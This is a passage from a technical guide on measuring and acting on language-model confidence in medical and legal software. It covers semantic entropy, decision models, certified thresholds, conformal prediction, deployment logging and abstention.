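The results seem too weak to support Han and colleagues' conclusion that the combined score is the more reliable indicator. With 94 cases, the margins of error are about 0.1 either way, which is larger than any gap between the combined score and plain agreement. For Claude, the first stated number did best. The scores also don't all apply to the same answer, since the first column concerns the first run and the others concern a vote. The table does show fairly clearly that repeated runs helped a lot with Gemini, whose stated confidence was close to useless, while 19 extra runs made almost no difference with GPT-5. All four models have successors,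 so a developer would have to repeat the comparison on the model in use.

Comparing repeated runs cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Let $q$ be the chance that a single run gives a particular wrong answer. If $q = 0.7$, the chance that 20 runs all give that answer is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%, so at least one run will almost certainly differ. If $q = 1$, every run gives the same wrong answer, however many there are. More runs give a better estimate of how often the model produces an answer, but they don't measure whether the answer is true.

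In the citation case, a model might misread counsel's argument as the court's reasoning in every run, which would produce a perfect score of 1.0. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* argues more generally that samples aren't independent evidence when they share the model's knowledge and the prompt's assumptions. To catch such an error, the software needs evidence that isn't affected by the same cause, such as the full text of the judgment. A second model can help too, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

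### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is easy when the answers are letters. Free text needs another step, because ten drafts of the discharge advice could use ten different wordings and still agree. *Semantic entropy* measures the spread of sampled answers over groups that share a meaning. The software samples several answers, puts those that mean the same thing into one group, and computes

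$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Suppose that seven of ten drafts advise discharge, two advise waiting for a troponin result, and one advises admission. Then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.$$

If all ten drafts agreed, $H$ would be 0, and if all ten gave different answers, it would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Unlike the majority share, entropy depends on how the minority splits. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has the same majority share of 0.7 but an entropy of 0.94.

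Mistakes can arise when the answers are grouped. Typically, another model judges whether two answers imply each other, so ten answers can require up to 45 comparisons on top of the ten runs. If that model groups "discharge" with "discharge once troponin is normal", the confidence score won't reflect the most important disagreement.

An entropy of 0.80 also can't be read directly as a probability. Jenane and colleagues note that such scores rank answers well but need rescaling first. They use Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, $p = \sigma(AH + B)$, to past answers marked right or wrong. The curve converts each entropy $H$ into a probability of error. When $A$ is positive, the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so discrimination doesn't change.

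Semantic entropy did best overall in experiments by Testoni and Calixto. They computed it from ten sampled answers to each of 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties, and compared it with token probabilities and with a confidence score that the model stated in a second step. Semantic entropy worked well even for Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest of the ten open models tested. The others included Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Mixtral 8x7B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and two models tuned on biomedical text. All ten belong to older generations, as do the three OpenAI models in a side analysis (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini).

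Still, this result probably overstates how well the method works. Each question had four options, and the software grouped answers by the letter chosen, so it did not need to determine whether two free-text answers meant the same thing.

Results also varied by specialty. DeepSeek-R1-70B got 93% of clinical psychology questions right but only 31% of those in speech-language pathology, where guessing would give 25%. No model scored above 35% there. Calibration and discrimination also varied by specialty and question type, so a hospital that has tested a score on cardiology questions can't assume it works in paediatrics.

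### Classifiers that read the model's internal state

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A developer can record the activations for a few thousand past answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. In the simplest version, with $h$ as the list of activations at the end of the answer,

$$c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

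where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Once trained, the classifier adds almost no computation per answer, but marking the answers used to train it takes hours of expert time in medicine or law. The classifier learns whatever separated right from wrong in its training set, and that may not carry over to another specialty or jurisdiction. It is also specific to one version of one model, because the same position in the list can stand for something else in a new version. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) calls hidden-state methods white-box because they need access to the model's internals. In practice, the user has to run the model on its own machines or persuade the provider to run the classifier.

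### Decision models

A *decision model* returns a probability for each listed option and writes no text. In the citation case, the software could send the model the paragraph and three options for what it records: the court's reasoning, counsel's argument or neither. The model might return 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

This type of model quickly became popular. TypeSafe AI released its model Jev on 14 September 2026, and within weeks Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and others had released rivals. Most of these rivals adapt an existing small language model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market*.

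Price is a large part of the appeal. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent Jev 346,009 requests for under $10, or less than three cents per thousand. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, paid one to six cents per thousand legal questions for four decision models, and seven to 66 cents for six models that write text.

TypeSafe has published little about how it trained Jev. The founder's announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), mentions a new architecture and a training method called reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Demir, citing the company's documentation, says the method optimises the probabilities against what turned out to be true rather than against human preferences. The model's size, training data and exact training procedure remain secret, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes,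 so outsiders can't explain its errors or rule out that its training data included the test questions.

Open imitations give some idea of how such training can work. One that Demir describes uses a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Squared error is an example. If an option is right with probability $p$ and the model states $q$, the expected penalty is

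$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. Both overstating and understating therefore cost the model something. But training only applies the penalty to the cases in the training set, and the probabilities can be badly off for a kind of case that was rare there.

Almeida claims that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true in that Jev writes no text and so can't invent a judgment, but it can still assign 95% to the wrong option.

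Developers should also check what the number labelled "confidence" means. For $K$ options, Jev's is

$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k - 1/K}{1 - 1/K},$$

as *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) reports from the documentation. In four smaller decision models, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that it equals one minus the entropy divided by its maximum, $\ln K$. For the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, Jev's formula gives 0.55 and the entropy formula gives 0.27. Neither is the 70% that the model assigned to its answer. A developer who moved from one model to another and kept a threshold of 0.5 would start rejecting answers that used to pass, so it's safer to use the option's probability directly.

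Independent tests in autumn 2026 found that Jev's probabilities are fairly good on ordinary questions. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), which includes images as well as text, measured an average calibration error of 4.5 points. In *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), the probability of Jev's top option had an AUROC of 0.94 on real tasks.

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that changing the order of the options lost many more correct answers than repeating the question in the same order, and that voting corrected little of this loss. *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026) found that decision models give inconsistent answers to related forms of a question. For example, the probabilities of "the paragraph supports this" and "the paragraph does not support this" should add up to 1, but developers can't rely on that. Yes-or-no probabilities may also need a threshold other than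 0.5. On a set of consumer contract terms labelled for unfairness, Deußer and colleagues raised the F1 score, which reflects both missed terms and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75 by tuning the threshold.

### When the needed information is missing

The most worrying result for medicine and law comes from an audit, cited by Demir, in which Jev's confidence could stay high even when the input held no information relevant to the answer. Out-of-date information can also make confidence unreliable. When *What Can't Jev Decide?* gave models a stale summary of events, AUROC ranged from 0.18 to 0.66. It was below 0.5 for 7 of 11 models, which means they were generally more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

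This is consistent with the good calibration figures. Calibration is an average over a test set, and in most test sets nearly every question includes the facts needed to answer it, unlike a hospital record with a missing troponin result.

Giving the model an option to defer or abstain doesn't solve the problem either. The same study added an option to hand the question to a stronger model, and Jev chose it for 3 of its 40 errors on real tasks. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), covering 8,742 items from 15 medical datasets, found that most models it tested had trouble both recognising that the right answer was missing and using an option to abstain.

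Models that write text have the same weakness. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all now superseded, on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one test, the researchers added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed, which the paper treats as a failure. But the warnings removed nothing from the questions, and GPT-5 stated about 81% confidence and got about 83% right, so it had no good reason to lower its confidence.

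The second experiment is more telling. It replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38.2% of questions, Mistral for 23.8% and GPT-5 for only 19.2%. Going by these figures alone, GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o. But GPT-5 stated more than 80% confidence in about a quarter of its wrong answers, compared with about 70% of GPT-4o's, so a threshold on stated confidence would have stopped far more of GPT-5's errors. (The rates for LLaMA-3 don't add up, and it is best to leave them aside.)

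Mistral's two kinds of score also differed, with its stated confidence averaging 99.8% and the probability of the letter it chose averaging 66%.

Despite its title, the experiment removed the right answer and left the facts about the patient unchanged. For many of these questions the accurate reply would have been "none of these", so some models may have avoided the replacement option because it didn't fit. A more direct test would delete a decisive finding and see whether the score drops. Until a score has passed such a test, the chest-pain assistant shouldn't use it to detect the missing troponin result. An ordinary rule that checks whether the field is empty will detect it reliably.

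### What is available from a text-only interface

| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities from the provider | Almost none | One doubtful word in a long answer |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens or a second call | Numbers that barely differ between right and wrong answers |
| Cross-run consistency | Text | Several more runs | Errors repeated in every run |
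| Semantic entropy | Text, and a way to group answers | Several more runs, plus grouping | Repeated errors, and bad grouping |
| Activation classifier | The model's internal state | Almost none after training | New kinds of case, new model versions |
| Decision model | A separate model's interface | One cheap call | Missing or outdated input |

The availability of token probabilities depends on the provider and sometimes on the model. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could get them for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5. If the provider returns only text, the developer can use stated confidence, cross-run consistency and semantic entropy. The developer can also use a decision model to check whether the source supports the finished text, but the score is then subject to that model's errors.

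Semantic entropy has the best evidence on clinical questions of the scores that need only text, but it is also the slowest. Han and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, took much longer per query than GPT-4o. Ten runs of such a model may be practical for a contract review that finishes overnight, but an emergency doctor deciding whether to discharge a patient may not be able to wait for them.

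## Setting a threshold and keeping it valid

Once the software has a score, someone has to decide how high it must be for an answer to go out without a person's review. That depends on how bad an error is compared with a deferral. Showing that the chosen threshold keeps errors down requires past cases with known right answers, and the result holds only while new cases resemble the old ones.

### What errors and deferrals cost

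Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right, $C_e$ the cost of a wrong answer that reaches the user, and $C_d$ the cost of passing the case to a person. Suppose for now that right answers cost nothing and that the person never errs. Answering then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_e$, while deferring costs $C_d$. Answering is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_d, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_d}{C_e}.$$

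If an error is 10 times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is $1 - 1/10 = 0.90$. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. A law firm can weigh a wrong citation against a lawyer's checking time in the same way, but it can't use the result to skip a check that a court requires.

As errors become more harmful, the threshold approaches 1 and the system stops answering. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a commercial breast-screening classifier. Under a policy that treated a missed cancer as unacceptable, the best strategy was for the software to clear no mammograms and leave all but the most certain positives to radiologists.

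If the human reviewer gets a fraction $h$ of the deferred cases wrong, deferring costs $C_d + hC_e$, and the threshold drops to $1 - C_d/C_e - h$. If errors are 100 times as costly as deferrals and the reviewer errs on 3% of deferred cases, the threshold is 0.96 instead of 0.99. $h$ should be the reviewer's error rate on cases near the threshold, which are probably harder than average.

The rule works only if $p$ is calibrated. Suppose that an error is as bad as 10 deferrals, and that a model states 95% confidence for a group of answers of which only 80% are right. The software would accept the whole group, and the errors would do as much harm on average as $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ deferrals per answer, twice the harm of deferring them all. Mistral-7B's stated confidence, which averaged 99.8% in the experiment by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, would pass almost any threshold. Other scores aren't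 probabilities of being right. One clinical agent, for example, requires 90% of repeated runs to agree, which is not the same as the 0.90 probability required above.

A developer can convert the score into a probability, for example with Platt scaling, or choose the cutoff by measuring the error rate among accepted cases, which only requires a score that ranks answers well. These approaches can lead to different decisions, because a cap on the error rate applies to an average, while the rule that weighs errors against deferrals applies to each case. Suppose a system accepts 900 cases with 9 errors and would be wrong on half of the next 100. Accepting those as well gives 59 errors in 1,000, or 5.9%, which satisfies a 10% cap. But if an error is as bad as 10 deferrals, the 50 errors from answering the extra 100 cases are as bad as 500 deferrals, whereas handing those cases over means only 100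 deferrals.

Kim and colleagues' method lets clinicians set a target, such as 99% reliability when the software rules out cancer, and finds the cutoff below which the cases as a group meet that target. But the software may be much less reliable than 99% for cases just below the cutoff.

### How many checked cases a claim needs

Suppose that experts check 300 randomly chosen accepted cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were $r$, the chance of this result would be $(1-r)^{300}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $r$ that makes this chance 5%:

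$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

A perfect record on 300 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. For $n$ cases without an error, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly $3/n$, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%, even though the observed rate is then 1%.

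Only accepted cases count towards the total, so a system that accepts half of the cases it receives has to process about 600 to produce 300 accepted ones. Experts need to label only those 300. The developer must also fix the threshold before looking at the labels.

Kim and colleagues ran two FDA-cleared mammography products on the same 1,000 past cases and set each product's cutoff so that no case it cleared as cancer-free had cancer. One product cleared 167 cases and the other 290. The product that cleared more had the lower AUROC, 0.882 against 0.928. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but with a cutoff this strict, one cancer with a very low score can stop the software from clearing hundreds of healthy patients.

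Zero misses in 290 cases would normally be consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 1%. Here the true rate could be higher still, because the researchers chose the cutoff by looking for zero misses in the same 1,000 cases. In routine screening, well under 1% of examinations find a cancer, so even software that cleared mammograms at random would miss a cancer in fewer than 1% of those it cleared. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cutoffs near 100% reliability depend on a few extreme scores and may be unstable. The comparison between the products is more convincing than the claim that either could safely clear cases alone.

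### A threshold with a proven limit on errors

A developer who tries many thresholds on the same data will tend to find one that looks good by luck. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, by Dong and Shinnou, gives a method that corrects for this and works with any score:

1. Freeze the model and its settings. Run it on a set of labelled questions, and record each answer's score and whether the answer was right.
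2. Before looking at the results, choose $K$ candidate thresholds, a maximum error rate $\alpha$, and a probability $\delta$ with which the guarantee may fail.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted answers $n$ and the errors $k$ among them.
4. Compute an upper limit on the true error rate at confidence $1-\delta/K$. Dividing $\delta$ by $K$ makes each limit stricter, to allow for the $K$ chances of a lucky result.
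5. Use the loosest threshold whose limit is no higher than $\alpha$. If there isn't one, report that the target is unattainable.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this procedure either returns no threshold or returns one whose true accepted-case error rate is at most $\alpha$.

Dong and Shinnou offer two ways to compute the limit. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which extends the calculation for 300 cases, is the highest error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would still occur with probability $\delta/K$. The Hoeffding limit, $k/n + \sqrt{\ln(K/\delta)/(2n)}$, is simpler but looser.

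In a hypothetical example with 1,000 answers, five candidate thresholds, a maximum error rate of 5% and $\delta = 5\%$, each limit needs 99% confidence.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Clopper–Pearson limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 700 | 24 | 3.4% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 15 | 2.5% | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.8% |
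| 0.9 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 9.8% |

With the Clopper–Pearson limit, the developer would choose a threshold of 0.7. The observed error rate at 0.6 is also below 5%, but 700 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above 5%. With the Hoeffding limit, no threshold qualifies.

Dong and Shinnou saw a similar difference on trivia questions, using semantic entropy as the score. They tested seven small, older open models and split the data at random 100 times. With a 5% cap, the Hoeffding limit yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models, while the Clopper–Pearson limit yielded one in every split for four. The effect of a stricter cap depends on the model. With Clopper–Pearson limits, lowering the cap from 10% to 5% reduced the share of questions answered from 99.9% to 62% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 52% to 24% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

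The experiments didn't quite follow the proof. The printed algorithm tries every score in the data as a threshold and uses the full $\delta$ for each. Dong and Shinnou justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, in which a tester checks thresholds in a set order and can use the full $\delta$ each time. But fixed-sequence testing has to stop at the first failure, and the printed algorithm continues. This may matter in practice. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the algorithm found a threshold for Vicuna-13B under the 5% cap in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error rate in those 14 was 5.5%. A developer who wants the proven guarantee should use a preset list of thresholds and divide $\delta$ by its length.

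The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. For the trivia questions, an answer counted as right if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or more. Under such a test, "Counsel argued that the tenant may withhold rent" might well count as a match for "The court held that the tenant may withhold rent", although only the second reports a ruling. In medicine and law, experts would have to do most of the labelling, and the size of the labelled set determines how strict a cap the developer can certify.

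### Conformal prediction sets

Software can return a shortlist instead of a single answer or no answer. *Conformal prediction* uses labelled past cases to turn any score into answer sets or decisions with a guaranteed average error rate, provided new cases resemble the old ones.

Take the citation case, with a decision model that sorts paragraphs into the court's reasoning, counsel's argument or neither. Suppose that a lawyer has labelled nine earlier paragraphs, and that the model gave the true option these probabilities, from highest to lowest:

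0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62, 0.35, 0.10

The developer wants the shortlist to contain the true option at least 80% of the time. Since $(9+1) \times 0.8 = 8$, the cutoff is the eighth value, 0.35. For a new paragraph, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.35. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give a shortlist with one entry, the court's reasoning. Probabilities of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 give two entries, the court's reasoning and counsel's argument, so the lawyer has to check the paragraph.

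This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new paragraph is like the other nine, the probability the model gives its true option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. The shortlist leaves out the true option only if that probability ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. In general, with $n$ past cases and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the probability that ranks $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ among the past cases, counting from the highest.

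The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine paragraphs that the lawyer might have labelled. For any one set, the true figure could easily be 68% or 92%. With several hundred labelled paragraphs, it would usually be within a few points of the target.

A poor score can also satisfy the guarantee, but its shortlists will be too long to be useful. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* applied conformal prediction to images of two tumour subtypes, where a shortlist with both amounts to abstention. All three models compared met the coverage targets, but with a 5% miss rate, the best one narrowed the answer to a single subtype for 41,570 (31.4%) more image tiles than one of the other two.

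Free text is harder because it has no fixed list of options. The developer can build a list by sampling several answers, but no cutoff can recover the right answer if the model never produces it.

### Errors among the patients a doctor acts on

When shortlists contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time overall, those with a single entry can still be wrong more than 5% of the time, and these are the ones doctors will mostly act on. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and 1,000 patients. If 600 patients get a shortlist with both diagnoses, none of those shortlists can be wrong. All 50 misses must then fall among the other 400 patients, whose error rate is 12.5%.

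*Act or Defer* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik, 2026) presents StratCP, a method that treats these groups of patients separately. It first selects patients for immediate action while limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of wrong calls among the patients selected. It compares each patient's score with the scores of past patients for whom the same call would have been wrong. If few of those patients scored as high, the evidence for the call is strong.

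The remaining patients get a shortlist for further tests or expert review. These cases are harder than average, so a cutoff based on all past patients would leave out the true diagnosis too often. StratCP applies its selection step to the past patients and calibrates the shortlists only on those it would have deferred, so that the 95% target applies to the deferred patients. It can also favour shortlists of related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of diabetic eye disease, so that the options lead to similar follow-up.

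One test of StratCP involved predicting from microscope slides whether brain tumours had a mutation in the IDH gene, which helps doctors classify them. With the limit set at 5%, the false discovery rate for calls of "mutated" was 4.6% with StratCP and 9.6% with standard conformal prediction. Jin, Moon and Zitnik explain in their poster, *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, that the standard method counted every shortlist with a single entry as a confident call, the practice that failed in the 1,000-patient example.

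Standard conformal prediction can also be too cautious. Across 39 eye conditions, it stayed within the same limit, with a rate of 0.040, but selected an average of 97.5 patients, while StratCP selected 119.2 at a rate of 0.048.

These tests used medical image models, RETFound for retinal images and UNI for tissue slides. Another version of *Act or Defer* extends the work to models that use health records to predict outcomes such as length of stay or pancreatic cancer. Neither version tested a language model's written answers. Jin and colleagues estimate that diagnosing from slides alone could save $1,650 and 8.7 days of laboratory time in some brain tumour cases, but this is a projection, since they list prospective trials as future work.

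The false discovery rate also has a weakness when the software selects few patients. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) gives an example with 100 groups of patients. In 90 groups the method selects nobody, which counts as an error share of zero. In the other 10, every patient it selects as low-risk is a mistake. The average is 10%, so the method meets a 10% limit even though all its selections are wrong. The paper's remedy is to select nobody unless the estimated chance of selecting at least one patient is at least 90%. Dong and Shinnou's limit avoids this problem because it applies to the error rate among accepted answers and doesn't average in the occasions when the system accepted nothing.

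### What breaks the guarantees

All these guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which roughly means that changing the order of the labelled and new cases would make no statistical difference. Dong and Shinnou's proof also requires the model and its text-generation settings to stay the same.

A provider's update therefore ends the guarantee, even if the new model is better. Suppose the old model got 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the system accepted 500 answers, 10 of them wrong. The new model gets only 50 wrong but gives almost every answer a high score, so the same threshold accepts 950 answers, 40 of them wrong. The error rate among accepted answers rises from 2% to 4.2%, although the model makes half as many errors overall. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. For example, an instruction to answer more briefly changes the token probabilities.

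A change in the patient population can invalidate a threshold even if the model stays the same. Kim and colleagues note that their cutoffs depend on how common the disease is. For example, suppose software clears 60% of healthy patients and 5% of sick ones. If 1% of patients are sick, about 1 in 1,200 of those cleared has the disease. If 20% are sick, as might happen when a hospital moves the software from screening to a specialist clinic, about 1 in 50 of those cleared has it.

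In law, the equivalent is a new court. If a developer sets a citation tool's threshold on judgments that are mostly the judge's own reasoning, the tool may do much worse on judgments from a court that summarises both sides' arguments at length before deciding.

An average can also hide a high error rate in one group. If a system accepts 900 adults with an error rate of 2% and 100 children with an error rate of 20%, the overall rate is 3.8%, which satisfies a 5% cap. An average can hide a high error rate for one type of decision in the same way. In a medical diagnosis experiment with four possible actions, *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) found that the baseline methods exceeded the allowed miss rate for some actions and fell below it for others. A method that controlled the miss rate for each action stayed close to the target for all four. For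 the chest-pain assistant, the error rate for "discharge" matters far more than the average over all its advice.

A separate guarantee for each group requires enough data from that group. To certify a 1% error limit for each of ten groups, a hospital would need about 300 error-free accepted cases in every group. It may never collect that many for a rare disease, and deferring all such cases may be the only safe choice.

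A large deployment in New York shows how overall figures can hide errors in a small group. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. The model predicted too many missed appointments for most of the day but too few in the evening, when it predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss theirs and 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the predictions, so they barely affected the overall figures. The mix of clinics also differed, with women's health accounting for 42.2% of evening appointments and 5.9% of the rest.

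Developers can break exchangeability from the start by leaving difficult cases out of the test data. In an intensive care unit in Bern, a model's average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory measurement grew from under two hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor could easily have taken the falling score as a sign of improvement. The developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one, but their analysis had excluded the times when key measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs.

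### What to log

Noori and colleagues found these problems with MedLog, a protocol for recording each use of a medical AI model. A record has nine fields:

- a header with times and identifiers
- the model and its version
- the user
- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
- internal artifacts, such as retrieved documents and uncertainty scores
- the output
- the outcome
- any feedback from the user

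The software creates the record when the model starts and adds to it as information arrives, so an outcome can be added weeks later. A record can point to the hospital's files instead of copying them, to limit the exposure of patient data.

MedLog makes internal artifacts optional, but an uncertainty-aware system should always record the confidence score, the threshold in force, and whether it answered, abstained or deferred. Without these entries, nobody can later calculate the coverage or the error rate among accepted cases. A law firm could keep a similar record, with the legal matter in place of the patient and a lawyer's verdict on the citation as the outcome.

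| Pilot | Task | Patients | Records | What the logs showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicting organ failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicting severe tetanus from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 | 39.8% of alerts at night had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% by day |
| San Diego | Extracting data for reports on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time |
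| New York | Predicting missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | AUROC fell by up to 0.084 in severe weather |

After the Bern pilot, the hospital stopped sending doctors alerts during the first hour, because alarms in that hour were about as frequent for patients who stayed stable as for those who later deteriorated, and doctors were already at the bedside.

Only the San Diego pilot involved a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. It gave seven answers to each question about a section of a patient's notes, and the software took a majority vote. Agreement among the seven answers was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant and 86.4% on whether there was an infection, which required more interpretation. Noori and colleagues report no accuracy figures for this pilot, and a model can repeat the same mistake seven times. The logs could help prioritize questions for checking, but they can't validate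 a threshold until someone adds the correct answers.

The pilot in Ho Chi Minh City has a different gap, because the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. Operators can find false alarms in such a log, but not patients whose condition worsened while their scores stayed low. To estimate missed cases, they have to log outputs both above and below the threshold.

### Sampling accepted cases

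A person answers each deferred case as part of normal work but usually doesn't answer the accepted ones, so errors in accepted cases can go unnoticed. The operator therefore has to send a random sample of accepted cases to an expert, much as lawyers sample the documents that a review tool has discarded.

Suppose a hospital checks 50 randomly chosen accepted cases each week, and the true error rate is 1%. One error in a week means little, since at least one turns up in about 39% of weeks. Three or more turn up in only about 1.4% of weeks, which makes three a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the true rate jumps to 5%, the trigger has a 46% chance of going off within a week and an 84% chance within three weeks. By then the system may have handled thousands of cases. An operator who can't accept that delay has to check more cases or raise the threshold temporarily after any known change,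 such as a model update.

MedLog lets operators reduce storage by sampling records or by keeping detailed traces only for risky cases. Checking mostly low-scoring cases is a good way to find errors, but it overstates the error rate. Checking only cases with known outcomes can also distort the error rate. In Bern, the chance of a new blood test within four hours was 74% after an alarm and 60% at comparison times, so patients with alarms were more likely to have the measurements needed to judge the prediction. The alarms may not have caused the extra tests, since doctors could have noticed the same deterioration themselves. Either way, operators need to check at least some randomly selected cases.

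### Recalibrating

When the sample shows a problem, the operator can label recent cases and compute a new threshold. In Kim and colleagues' approach, clinicians decide how reliable a negative result must be, and local data determine the threshold that achieves it. The threshold can therefore change after an update without clinicians having to decide again how much risk is acceptable. The share of cases left for human review may also change, so the hospital has to check that it has enough staff.

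The Bern team took similar precautions before its pilot began. It had trained its models on older records, and the hospital changed its data system in 2024. The team first tested the models on past patients from the new system, then briefly ran them without showing doctors the alerts. A developer could do the same with a new language model by keeping the old version in use while the new one processes the same cases, and having experts label enough of the new outputs to set its threshold.

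Frequent recalibration can raise the chance that at least one threshold breaks the cap. If a hospital sets a new threshold every month with $\delta = 5\%$, and the chances of failure are independent, this probability can reach $1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$ over a year. To keep it to 5%, the hospital can use $\delta = 5\%/12 \approx 0.4\%$ each month. Certifying a 1% limit at a single preset threshold then takes about 545 error-free accepted cases a month instead of 299. Quarterly recalibration takes about 435 a quarter, so a hospital with few experts to label cases may do better recalibrating every quarter and after each model update.

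## What the software does when confidence is low

A threshold identifies answers the software shouldn't release as they are, but someone still has to decide what the software does instead. It can abstain, ask for missing information, retrieve documents, call a stronger model, or stop before a step that is hard to undo. It can also pass the case to a clinician or lawyer, but their time is scarce, so it is often worth trying one of the other responses first.

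| Response | When it can help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Nothing the software can do would settle the question | The user still has no answer |
| Ask | The user knows the missing fact or can find it out | The user's time, and a delay if it takes a test |
| Retrieve | A document contains the answer | A short delay, and the risk of misleading documents |
| Call a stronger model | The facts are there, but the case is hard | A higher price per case |
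| Stop | The next step would be hard to undo | Work waits for approval |

What the software should do depends on why the score is low. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 120 papers and reports its own experiments, points out that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a gap in the model's knowledge calls for retrieval or deferral. A single score can't distinguish these two causes, so the developer needs a second check, such as the rule that looks for empty fields in the record.

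### Abstaining

Abstention is the easiest response to build. When the score falls below the threshold, the software discards the draft and tells the user it can't answer reliably. Alternatively, the developer can add "I don't know" to the answers the model can choose from.

*When silence is safer*, a review of studies on abstention in healthcare, distinguishes two reasons to withhold an answer. Abstention is uncertainty-driven when confidence is low and safety-driven when the answer could cause harm. The two need separate triggers. A model may be right about the fatal dose of a drug, and the software may still have good reason not to give it to an anonymous user. Retrieving a document or calling a stronger model could resolve low confidence, but it wouldn't make that answer safer to give.

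The review found that most systems rely on auxiliary tools to decide when to abstain. Experiments in which the model makes this decision itself suggest why.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a benchmark called MedAbstain from US medical licensing questions and a private set of clinical reasoning questions. They tested each question in four versions:

- the original question
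- the original with an added option to abstain, at a random position in the list
- a version from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed details needed for the answer
- that shortened version with the option to abstain

The study removed facts about the patient and checked whether confidence dropped, measuring uncertainty by the number of options in a conformal shortlist built to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. This is close to the test that the experiment on Indian exam questions lacked.

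Removing the decisive facts lowered the models' confidence only a little, which matters more for a hospital than the effect on the shortlists. Removing them affected the shortlists much less than adding the option to abstain did, and the two changes together had the largest effect. Machcha and colleagues conclude that an explicit option leads to safer abstention. However, some of the increase in shortlist length may be mechanical, because an extra option takes probability from the others and gives the shortlist one more possible entry. A longer shortlist is also no improvement when the question is intact and has a clear answer.

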